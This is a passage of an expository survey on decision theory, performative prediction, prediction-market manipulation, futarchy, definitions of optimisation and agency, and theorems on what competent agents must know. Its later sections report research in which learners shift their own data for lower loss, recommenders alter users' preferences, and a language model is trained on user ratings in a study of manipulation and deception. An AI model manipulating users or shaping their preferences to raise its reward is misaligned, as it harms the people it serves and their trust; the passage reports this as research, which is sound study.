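Other recent work relaxes the assumption that a single forecaster causes every change in the data. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, study several firms whose prices jointly affect demand. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from outside causes and the rest responds to the model. When α = 1, the model has no influence, as in Savage's theory. If α is constant, the condition for retraining to work becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β). In the version of the house price example where retraining diverged, it would converge if more than a third of the data came from outside causes. But if those causes change quickly, retraining will still lag behind them.

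### Evidence from schools, hospitals and websites

Most of this work is theoretical, and field studies suggest that the strength of the effect varies a great deal. Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts which students are at risk of not graduating, so that teachers can help them. Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated it with nearly a decade of data. They compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the threshold for a warning, who should otherwise be very similar. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data could not rule out that they had no effect. The system ranked students accurately by risk, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because if the warnings had worked very well, many of the predictions would have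 turned out false.

In medicine, a prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts or help prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts models that predict death with models that predict a return to hospital. Suppose that a model flags 100 patients as certain to die, and that 70 of them would die with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 and all of them die, the model's record will be perfect, and nobody will see its 30 mistakes. Suppose instead that a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital, that 40 would have done so, and that extra care prevents half of these returns. The model will then seem to exaggerate the risk. If the hospital retrains it on the new data, the model might give these patients lower scores, and the hospital might then withdraw the care that was working.

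Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this point in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. A model can harm patients and still distinguish well between those who live and those who die. They also showed that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed any outcomes and is therefore useless for deciding on treatment. Accuracy after deployment doesn't show whether a model helps, so hospitals need to compare patients treated with and without its advice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises a similar doubt about social predictions. Forecasters can find predictors that influence events and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes. This leaves open whether the predictions are worth having.

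Online experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect because researchers can assign the published number at random. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied about 100,000 new comments on a news site and added a single false vote to some of them. A false upvote made the first reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. But readers corrected false downvotes, so those comments did not end up with lower scores.

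In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts inverted the popularity ranking in an online music market with 12,207 participants. Most songs moved towards their false rank, but the very best songs eventually recovered. In Lee and Zrnic's terms, listeners' own tastes supplied part of the data, and a false ranking could not completely change those tastes.

### Prediction markets

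A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. People usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance of the event. As with the manager's bets on promotions, this reading can be wrong if traders can influence the event.

Some contracts are bets on events that are very easy to influence. Before the cryptocurrency company Coinbase held its earnings call in October 2025, traders on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words people would say during it. At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3". There was no sign that he had placed a bet, but he said the words because other people had, so the market changed the event it was supposed to predict.

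The record of an event can also be easier to change than the event itself, and far more people might be able to change it. In November 2025 an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket used the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture the town. The institute removed the edit by the next morning.

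US law requires exchanges like Kalshi to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Exchanges can also punish people involved in manipulation. In February 2026 Kalshi announced that it had fined a candidate for governor of California about $2,000 and banned him for five years for betting roughly $200 on his own candidacy. The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, publicised the case in an advisory. Such bans work best when the exchange knows who its traders are and who can affect the event, but they don't stop an insider from asking a friend to bet.

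A market can limit the size of bets without knowing who the traders are. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers with deliberately throwing certain pitches badly so that associates could win bets on them. Both men denied the charges. Major League Baseball's betting partners then limited bets on a single pitch to $200. The reasoning is the same as for an insurer who covers only part of a house's value. The limit also reduces what an honest trader can earn from good information, so a market that is safer from manipulation may produce worse forecasts.

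### Choosing policies by conditional markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Voters would decide what to aim for, such as higher national income, and traders would bet on how well each policy would achieve it. The government would adopt the policy with the best predicted result, and bets on the other policies would be refunded.

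Critics reply that these prices show what people would expect on learning that a policy had been adopted, which may differ from what the policy would cause. Suppose a company wants to know whether to replace its chief executive. It is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, and only the board knows which. With the present chief executive it will earn 100 if sound and 40 if in trouble, and a new one would add 10 in either case. Traders expect the board to replace the chief executive 90% of the time if the company is in trouble and 10% of the time if it is sound. The market prices should then be:

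- Replace: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 110 = 56
- Keep: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 94

The market price is 38 higher if the chief executive stays than if he is replaced, although replacing him would raise earnings by 10. A replacement is bad news about the company, and the price reflects this as well as the benefit of replacing him. Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that futarchy therefore implements evidential decision theory, and the blogger Dynomight pressed this objection to futarchy in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025).

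Hanson answered that the flaw is minor, because it arises only when the people deciding know something that traders don't. If the board members could trade too, prices would reflect what they know. The timing of the decision also matters. Suppose one project will certainly earn 60, another is equally likely to earn 100 or nothing, and traders expect to learn the risky project's outcome before the company decides. They will pay up to 100 for the risky project today, because their bets will be void if it turns out to be worthless. A company that unexpectedly decided today, using these prices, would choose a project worth only 50 on average. Announcing the decision date in advance avoids this mistake. It is harder to be sure that a board has no private information left, particularly about its own intentions.

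The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. If the company tossed a coin in 5% of cases and voided all bets in the others, traders could infer nothing about the company from the choice in the cases where bets counted. The prices would be 80 for replacing the chief executive and 70 for keeping him, and the difference would correctly measure the benefit of 10. But a bet on either option would count only one time in forty, so traders would have little reason to do research unless the stakes were very large.

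Traders can profit by changing the decision, and randomness helps with this problem too. Someone who has bet heavily on one policy may push down the price of its rival to keep the bet from being void. Yiling Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, showed that traders have a reliable incentive to report honestly only if every option has some chance of being chosen, including those traders rate worst. A company may accept this when it is testing two website designs, but a government seems much less likely to accept it for a decision about war.

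## Definitions of optimisation as moving the world towards a target, from 2008

Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can predict very little about what a thing will do from knowing only that it maximises expected utility. A trader who pushes down a price to protect a bet is plainly trying to achieve something, and we can describe her as maximising expected utility. We can describe a rock in the same way if we assign a utility of 1 to sitting still and 0 to everything else.

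The description is more informative when we already know something the agent values. Someone who pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange, and another $1 to swap it back, ends up with the same fruit and $2 less. If she prefers more money, she has made a mistake. We don't know of anything the rock values. One remedy is to allow only utility functions that concern a thing's surroundings instead of its own behaviour, or that are simple enough to make the thing easier to predict.

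Since 2008, several researchers have instead defined optimisation by its effect, which is to move the world into a state it probably wouldn't have reached otherwise. According to *Defining optimization*, a research group's overview, people tend to feel that they know optimisation when they see it. The group still counts finding an exact definition among its core problems.

### Counting the better outcomes

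The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. If the agent achieves an outcome x, its optimisation power in bits is

−log₂ (the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as x).

The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because 2/8 = 2⁻². An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20.

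Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the share with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for instance if the agent does nothing. The house with old wiring in the earlier example has a 0.80 chance of surviving the year, so survival scores −log₂ 0.80 = 0.32 bits and a fire scores 0. New wiring raises the chance of survival to 0.95 and the expected score from 0.26 to 0.31 bits. Only the increase of 0.05 bits seems to be the owner's achievement, because doing nothing has an expected score of 0.26. The increase would be the same if the house were worth a thousand times as much, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

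Unlike the entropy in Touchette and Lloyd's bound, this measure distinguishes a house that is certainly standing from one that has certainly burnt down. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it into the position that saves the world removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps as waste heat. The agent still gains, because it cares about the switch and not the heat.

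A high score is evidence of an optimiser only if we can say what it wanted without working backwards from the result. If we toss a fair coin 30 times, whatever sequence appears scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by counting the length of the message needed to describe what the mind wants. Specifying the sequence takes 30 bits, so supposing such a mind doesn't make the explanation any shorter. There must also be no simpler explanation. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough to explain the sequence, and the same kind of explanation covers the rock. A commenter added that a good result can even be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that there wasn't one, although chance would produce a result this good only once in 1,024 times.

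The score also has little to do with effort. Typing 100 digits of one's choice hits a target of one in 10¹⁰⁰, which scores 332 bits. Having exactly a trillion dollars, out of all whole-dollar fortunes up to that amount, scores only 40 bits. A better default helps in some cases. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco would score more in a desert than in Berkeley, because it is less likely there by default, but adds that finding the right default is most of the problem. Yudkowsky deliberately left effort out because it depends on who is searching; chess might be a pointless exercise to a sufficiently powerful mind. This is a fair reason to keep effort separate from the score, but it means that a high score need not indicate a capable agent.

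### Searching for options and steering the world

Abram Demski objected that "possible outcomes" means different things for different optimisers. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes a selection process as one that can generate an option, score it, discard it and try another, as a program does when it designs something by trial and error. Only the final choice matters, and we can compare it with a random option from the same set. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and each action affects which actions are possible next. To calculate the missile's optimisation power, we need probabilities for flights that never took place, and we have to decide what an unguided missile would have done.

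A controller need not change the state. For Demski, a gambler who tries several slot machines to find the best one is a controller even if playing leaves the machines unchanged, because she pays for every bad spin. Similarly, the operator had to spoil Monday's setting to learn how her machine responded.

Many systems both search and control. A chess program searches through possible moves, but it also has to play each game well from start to finish. Because the search takes place in a model and the control takes place in the world, a system can succeed at search and fail at control. Suppose an owner uses a computer to compare 1,024 plans for protecting a house and picks the best. As a search, this scores 10 bits. But if the computer's model of fire is badly wrong, the plan may not protect the house at all, and would then achieve nothing as control. Savage's theory is about choosing well from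 a decision table, and whoever draws up the table has to get the consequences right.

Demski doesn't have an exact definition of selection or control. His best attempt is that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this distinction, because it selects among many variants but each generation has to survive. He also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing one system, with decision theory being an analysis of a controller from the inside.

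### Returning to the target after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without requiring a separate optimiser. Such a system tends to move from any of a wide range of configurations, called its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes the estimate from 1.2 to 3 while the program is running, it takes longer but still arrives at 1.414. Similarly, if somebody removes a wall at night, a building crew puts it back the next day. Billiard balls don't qualify because, although they come to rest, moving one changes where the others stop. A rock doesn't qualify either, because the configurations it stays in are the ones it started in. Flint also excludes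 the universe as a whole, or counts it as extremely weak at best, because the disordered configurations it drifts towards already make up nearly all the possible ones.

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley qualifies as an optimising system, but only weakly, since a barrier on the slope would stop it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot could lift the ball over the barrier. It also adds a weakness, because changing a few bits of the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. A tree can regrow after someone cuts it off at the base, yet it has no separate part that optimises the rest. Flint uses this point to explain why it seems absurd to call a man's liver an optimiser of his income, even though he would stop making money if it failed. Flint replies that the man and the economy together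 form an optimising system, and that the question of which part does the optimising need not have an answer.

Critics pointed out that mathematicians already call such a target an attractor. The clause about disturbances adds nothing, since disturbing a system just gives it a new starting point. The definition also doesn't mention learning, so it covers epidemics and runaway global warming as well as builders.

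A more basic difficulty is that a target's size depends on how states are described. A house is half of the possibilities if the only states are "house" and "no house", but a minute fraction of them if a state specifies the position of every brick. If size is measured by probability instead, the target is small only under the probabilities that would hold without the builders, because a house is the most likely result once a competent crew is on the site. This requires the comparison with an absent optimiser that looking at the whole system had seemed to avoid.

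### Shortening the description of the world

In 2021 John Wentworth connected this picture to expected utility through the theory of codes. A code keeps messages short on average by giving short labels to likely states and long labels to unlikely ones. The ideal label for a state of probability p is −log₂ p bits long. Wentworth took a model in which good states are likely and defined optimisation as reducing the expected length of the world's description in that model's code.

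For a utility function u over finitely many states, the model is

Q(x) = e^u(x) / Σ e^u(y),

where the sum is over all states y. Suppose "no house" has utility 0 and "house" has utility ln 3. The model then gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and their labels are 2 bits and 0.415 bits long. If a crew raises the actual chance of a house from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected length falls from 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.415 = 1.84 bits to 0.57. A higher expected utility always means a shorter expected description, so the two goals lead to the same choices.

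If P is the actual distribution, the expected length splits into two parts:

−Σ P log₂ Q = −Σ P log₂ P + Σ P log₂ (P/Q).

The first part is the entropy of P. The second is the divergence of P from Q, which is 0 only when P and Q are the same. Wentworth's own formula has P and Q the wrong way round in the second part. For a 0.1 chance of a house, that order would give a total of 2.19 bits instead of 1.84.

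| Actual chance of a house | Entropy | Divergence | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.37 | 1.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The agent would rather be certain of a house than have the 0.75 chance that a perfect match between the world and the model would give, so it is not trying to make the two match. Minimising the divergence is the same as maximising utility only if the entropy is fixed, as it happens to be between the rows for 0.10 and 0.90.

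Wentworth holds the entropy constant by describing more of the world. Suppose the owner can either accept a random draw that yields a house with probability 0.75 or guarantee the house. If the description includes the result of the draw even when she ignores it, the entropy is 0.81 in both cases. If the enlarged model treats the two results of the draw as equally likely, the divergence is 1 for accepting the draw and 0.60 for guaranteeing the house. The guaranteed house is now the closer match, though not a perfect one.

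These bits can't measure how much optimisation took place. Doubling every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but it doubles the saving from 1.27 to 2.54 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that the difference in bits between two acts is their difference in expected utility. The post also considers measuring utility from the worst outcome, but the score then depends on how bad that outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening.

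The objection about effort also applies. Suppose a wall has ten rows of ten pigeonholes, and one person wants ten heavy rocks in the bottom row while another wants them in the top row. Each target is one arrangement in about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but the second takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy is scarce and has other uses, so using more of it would show up in a description of the rest of the world. That seems right if the description covers those uses. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) includes resource use in the measure itself, dividing the work a system does towards a goal by the amount of irreversible computation it uses. Someone outside the system still has to specify the goal.

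*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) makes the default an explicit input. It defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a level of power k, a target function g and an initial distribution p over states, and returns a new distribution. With no power the distribution stays at p, and as power grows without limit the expected value of g approaches its maximum. One such rule multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Under this rule, if g is 1 for states with a house and 0 otherwise, a power of about 4.4 raises the chance of a house from 0.1 to 0.9. The definition makes the comparison clear, but whoever uses it has to supply p.

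### Preferences as predictions

Wentworth's construction closely resembles active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent tries to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses, either by changing its predictions or by acting. The theory also treats the agent's preferences as predictions, which Friston often builds by applying the same exponential formula to a utility function.

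Learning and optimising can both reduce the same mismatch between a model and the world. A forecaster who gives houses a probability of 0.75, but finds them only one time in ten, should lower the forecast to 0.1. A builder who wants a house keeps the 0.75 as a target and changes the world to match it. An agent that does both needs one distribution for its forecasts and another for its targets, because a builder who also used 0.75 as her forecast before starting work might order the furniture too early.

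A common worry about active inference is that the easiest way to avoid surprises is to sit in a dark room. One answer is that some predictions don't adapt, so an animal that goes on predicting food will find the dark room surprising. In Friston's formula, actions also score better for the information they are expected to yield, whereas in Bellman's equation information has value only through the losses it helps to avoid later.

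*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) adds a term for empowerment, which grows with the range of states the agent can reach and with how reliably its actions lead to them. We can measure empowerment as the information the agent's action gives about the next state. If the house owner picks at random between old and new wiring, her choice gives only 0.04 bits of information about whether there will be a fire. If her choice fully determined whether there was a fire, it would give one bit. The paper says the formal grounds for its definition of agency are rather weak.

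### What the agent would do if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. The paper argues that we can't recognise an agent by its results alone, using the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plumber could, but if the pipe were wider, only the plumber would do something else.

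The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has time to learn about the change will start going left.

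Such experiments can also separate means from ends. If the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents maximise expected utility after every change, so the theorem doesn't explain why anything should behave like a maximiser. Another is that the experimenter can alter every mechanism at will. A further assumption fails when a human and a robot share a goal, and the procedure then treats them as a single agent.

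This definition classifies some systems differently from Flint's. Under Flint's definition, a room with a thermostat is an optimising system because it returns to its set temperature after someone opens a window. But if the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. They say the same of a program that learns by trial and error and then stops learning. The result also depends on what the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like the mouse's goal.

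MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of degree. In their example, a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. For each possible rate of success at reaching the cheese, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, then use the one that best predicts the real mouse. The score is how much this prediction improves on a random guess. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under the prediction and −0.69 under a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the goal of avoiding cheese predicts its moves just as well.

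Multiplying the utilities by any number other than zero doesn't change this score, which solves the problem with Wentworth's bits. The score is also zero for any goal the system can't affect, such as one about tomorrow's weather. But it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how far the world moves. A single choice between two options scores at most 0.69, whether a piece of cheese or the survival of a city is at stake.

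In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will reach whichever way it goes, so random behaviour becomes as good as any. A score of zero seems acceptable in that case. Their more serious objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and many experiments would not distinguish these goals. With two mice, each mouse's best move may also depend on what the other expects it to do, which quickly makes the calculation unmanageable. MacDermott and colleagues can accept part of this, since they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. An observer who cares about different details may then reasonably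 reach a different score.

### Joining expected utility to a basin of attraction

In 2022 a group of researchers tried to connect expected utility to Flint's definition. This connection would also answer the complaint about the rock, because if maximisers reach their goals from more starting points than other agents, then to call something a maximiser is to predict which state the world will move towards.

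The group assigned probabilities and utilities to whole histories of a system, because it makes little sense to ask how likely a configuration is without saying when. A set of histories can then be treated as a proposition in Jeffrey's theory, and its value is its desirability. They regarded the space of possible histories as part of somebody's map of the world, since only one history happens. On this view, the size of a target always depends on whose map we use, in both Flint's definition and Yudkowsky's.

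They found three ways to represent an act:

- At certain moments the agent chooses which of several sets of histories will contain the true one, as when the house owner decides each spring whether to clear the brush.
- The agent chooses the rules by which the system changes, like someone who installs a thermostat and leaves.
- The agent is part of the system, like the robot in the valley, and its way of making decisions is a feature of the starting configuration.

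They conjectured that the system becomes a more robust optimiser as the agent's set of available acts grows, but they didn't prove it. A simple case suggests the conjecture needs a restriction. Suppose a ruin has utility 0, a house 1 and a mansion 3, and the target set contains the house and the mansion. A builder who can only build houses reaches the target every time. If she gains the option of a gamble with an even chance of a mansion or a ruin, she will take it, because its expected utility is 1.5, and she will then miss the target half the time. The conjecture is much safer if every state in the target has utility 1 and every other state has utility 0. Expected utility then equals the probability of reaching the target, and an additional option can't lower the best available probability.

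Even then, the agent's beliefs have to be accurate. An owner convinced that a lucky charm prevents fires may maximise expected utility by buying one, but her house will be as likely to burn as before.

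## AI systems that predict the state and AI systems that change it, from 2020

The owner with the lucky charm goes wrong because she misjudges what her acts will do. An agent that reliably achieves its goals must be right about some things, and since 2024 several theorems have specified what it must have learned about its environment. These theorems matter for AI because developers can often see that a system succeeds without knowing what it has learned.

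### What a competent agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that keep choosing well when their environment changes. Suppose a traveller takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. An experimenter tells her that a cloud-seeding machine will cause rain with probability λ, and that otherwise the weather will take its usual course. If p is the usual chance of rain, the new chance is λ + (1 − λ)p. If she starts taking the umbrella at λ = 0.375, the experimenter can infer that p is 0.20.

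The experimenter can also test for causal knowledge by changing variables himself. A traveller who understands barometers will ignore hers if he pushes its needle to "storm", but she will take the umbrella if he lowers the air pressure itself. Her reactions to enough such changes reveal a causal model of which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses perfectly after every such change, then for almost all tasks its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its choices fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any of these changes. The proof assumes that the observer knows what the agent wants,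 and that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. The second assumption is essentially Savage's assumption that an act doesn't affect the state, as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Richens and Everitt thought it mainly simplified the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents that do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms its products.

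*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a second theorem, in which the agent's goals vary and its environment stays fixed. Suppose that each push by a robot opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to learn this number from the robot's behaviour. The observer tells the robot to light a red or a green lamp and then push the closed door ten times. The robot succeeds if it lights red and the door opens at most three times, or if it lights green and the door opens more than three times. Lighting red succeeds with probability 0.65, so a competent robot lights red. If the observer lowers the threshold from three openings to two, lighting red succeeds with probability only 0.38, and the robot should light green. The observer can infer from the threshold at which the robot switches that the door opens about three times in ten.

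The theorem covers goals with up to n steps in a set order, including goals that offer a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

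| Steps, n | Shortfall, δ | Largest error if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but its goals are much longer. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability. If P is 0.001, an agent that is perfect at 101 steps could still be wrong by 0.0045, more than four times P.

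The theorem applies only if the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can see the state and get from any state to any other. Irreversible disasters, such as a house burning down, violate the last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover some of the outcomes we would most like an agent to understand. It also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach immediately even if its choices can't be used to infer useful bounds on any of the environment's probabilities. For example, such an agent needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to open a door, but not how likely either is to work.

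In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, consistent with the formula.

The original proof doesn't allow an agent to choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin to pick its lamp wins half the time whatever the door is like, which is at least half as often as the best robot, so it can reach δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that randomising agents still reveal a model if δ is below 0.5, although the bound on the error grows without limit as δ approaches 0.5. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over the tests. If the robot falls 5% short of the best success rate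 on the bet with a threshold of three, it must be lighting the wrong lamp about 11% of the time, and similar reasoning limits its mistakes on other bets. Under this weaker assumption, the bound on the error doesn't shrink to zero, however long the goals are. Nayebi also finds that agents that can't see the whole state must remember enough of the past to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

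### How this differs from Savage

Lighting a lamp is a bet, and Savage also inferred probabilities from bets. His bettors couldn't affect the events they bet on, whereas the robot pushes the door itself. The robot still can't mislead the observer as the jockey could by holding back her horse, because the goal specifies exactly which action counts, and a gentler push would be a different action. The observer measures how the door responds to a given push, which the robot can't change.

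More importantly, the bets in Savage's theorem reveal what an agent believes, whether or not it is true. The owner with the lucky charm could satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and Richens and colleagues point out that one may even be able to assign beliefs and a utility to a policy of acting entirely at random. The bets in their own theorem reveal facts about the environment, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds. If one instead measures success by the agent's own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model. Either way, the theorem shows only that someone could extract the information from the agent's choices, not that the agent consults a model when it plans.

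Harwood and colleagues found that an agent's choices under a single reward can contain very little of this information, so it is the variety of goals that forces the agent to learn. Nayebi shows that even if the agent performs perfectly on every goal, the recovered model gives the probability of each result if the agent takes a given action, but not what would have happened in the same case if it had acted differently. The records of house fires also lacked this information. To be competent, an agent therefore needs the probabilities that Jeffrey's formula uses in the house example, but not beliefs about the finer states that would make Savage's formula usable again.

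### Learners that changed their own data

These theorems concern agents built to pursue goals. A system built only to predict may also start to change the world if its training happens to reward doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) devised small tests to see when this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers with mean 0, and its loss is the squared error. The right prediction for both is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers otherwise have variance 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average loss of 2 per round, while always predicting 0 for the first and slightly more than 0.5 for the second gives an average loss of only about 1.25.

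An ordinary learning algorithm, which adjusts its predictions to reduce the current error, learned the correct prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner whose second prediction happened to be high had an easier number to predict afterwards, so it was more likely to be copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the false prediction, although the loss they were supposed to reduce was the same.

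In the second test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move:

| | Defected last round | Cooperated last round |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

The previous move is already fixed, and defecting is better by 0.5 in both columns. A learner that maximises only the present round's reward should therefore defect, even though always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5. Population-based training again favoured the learners that gave up present reward for a better state.

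Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes cooperated without any population. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards, so it estimated only the immediate reward from each action and usually took the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. While it was mostly cooperating, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it recorded rewards near 0 for cooperation, compared with rewards near −0.5 for defection while it was mostly defecting. These averages made cooperation look as good as defection. The algorithm credited an action with a state that the action merely indicated, which is the mistake Lewis accused Jeffrey's theory of making.

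Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that when a learner improved its surroundings, another learner got the benefit. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in both tests, though with ten learners and very frequent selection they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in a simulation of a news service, in which every article a user saw increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Some drift was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation, but at equal accuracy above 60%, the recommenders with population-based training had caused more drift than the others.

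### When the user's preferences are part of the state

It is easy to measure such drift but harder to say what is wrong with it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared a recommender that was free to change its simulated users' preferences with one that paid a penalty for doing so. One of its comparisons came out as follows:

| Preferences that supply the score | No penalty | Penalty |
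|---|---|---|
| Those users had by then | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current satisfaction would prefer the recommender without the penalty, while the users would have rejected it at the outset.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a system that can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but once he has seen some, he believes them and rates each further one at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system that adds up the ratings he gives at the time will lose 100 by showing him theories in the first round, recover it in the second and be ahead from the third. Using Bob's initial preferences throughout avoids this, but if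 he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, it will keep showing them to him forever.

Adding Bob's preferences to the state in Bellman's equation lets it predict how he changes, but someone must still decide whether his earlier or later preferences determine the payoffs. The numbers don't determine this choice, because they would be the same if the system were encouraging Bob to take up a sport that he dislikes at first and then comes to love. Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of defining the goal and found that each either allows influence that seems clearly bad or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. In Savage's theory, both the state and the agent's utility are fixed, so this choice doesn't arise.

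### Language models that learn from their users' ratings

Companies that run chatbots can collect thumbs up or down from users at no cost, and would like to train the language models behind the chatbots on these ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts.

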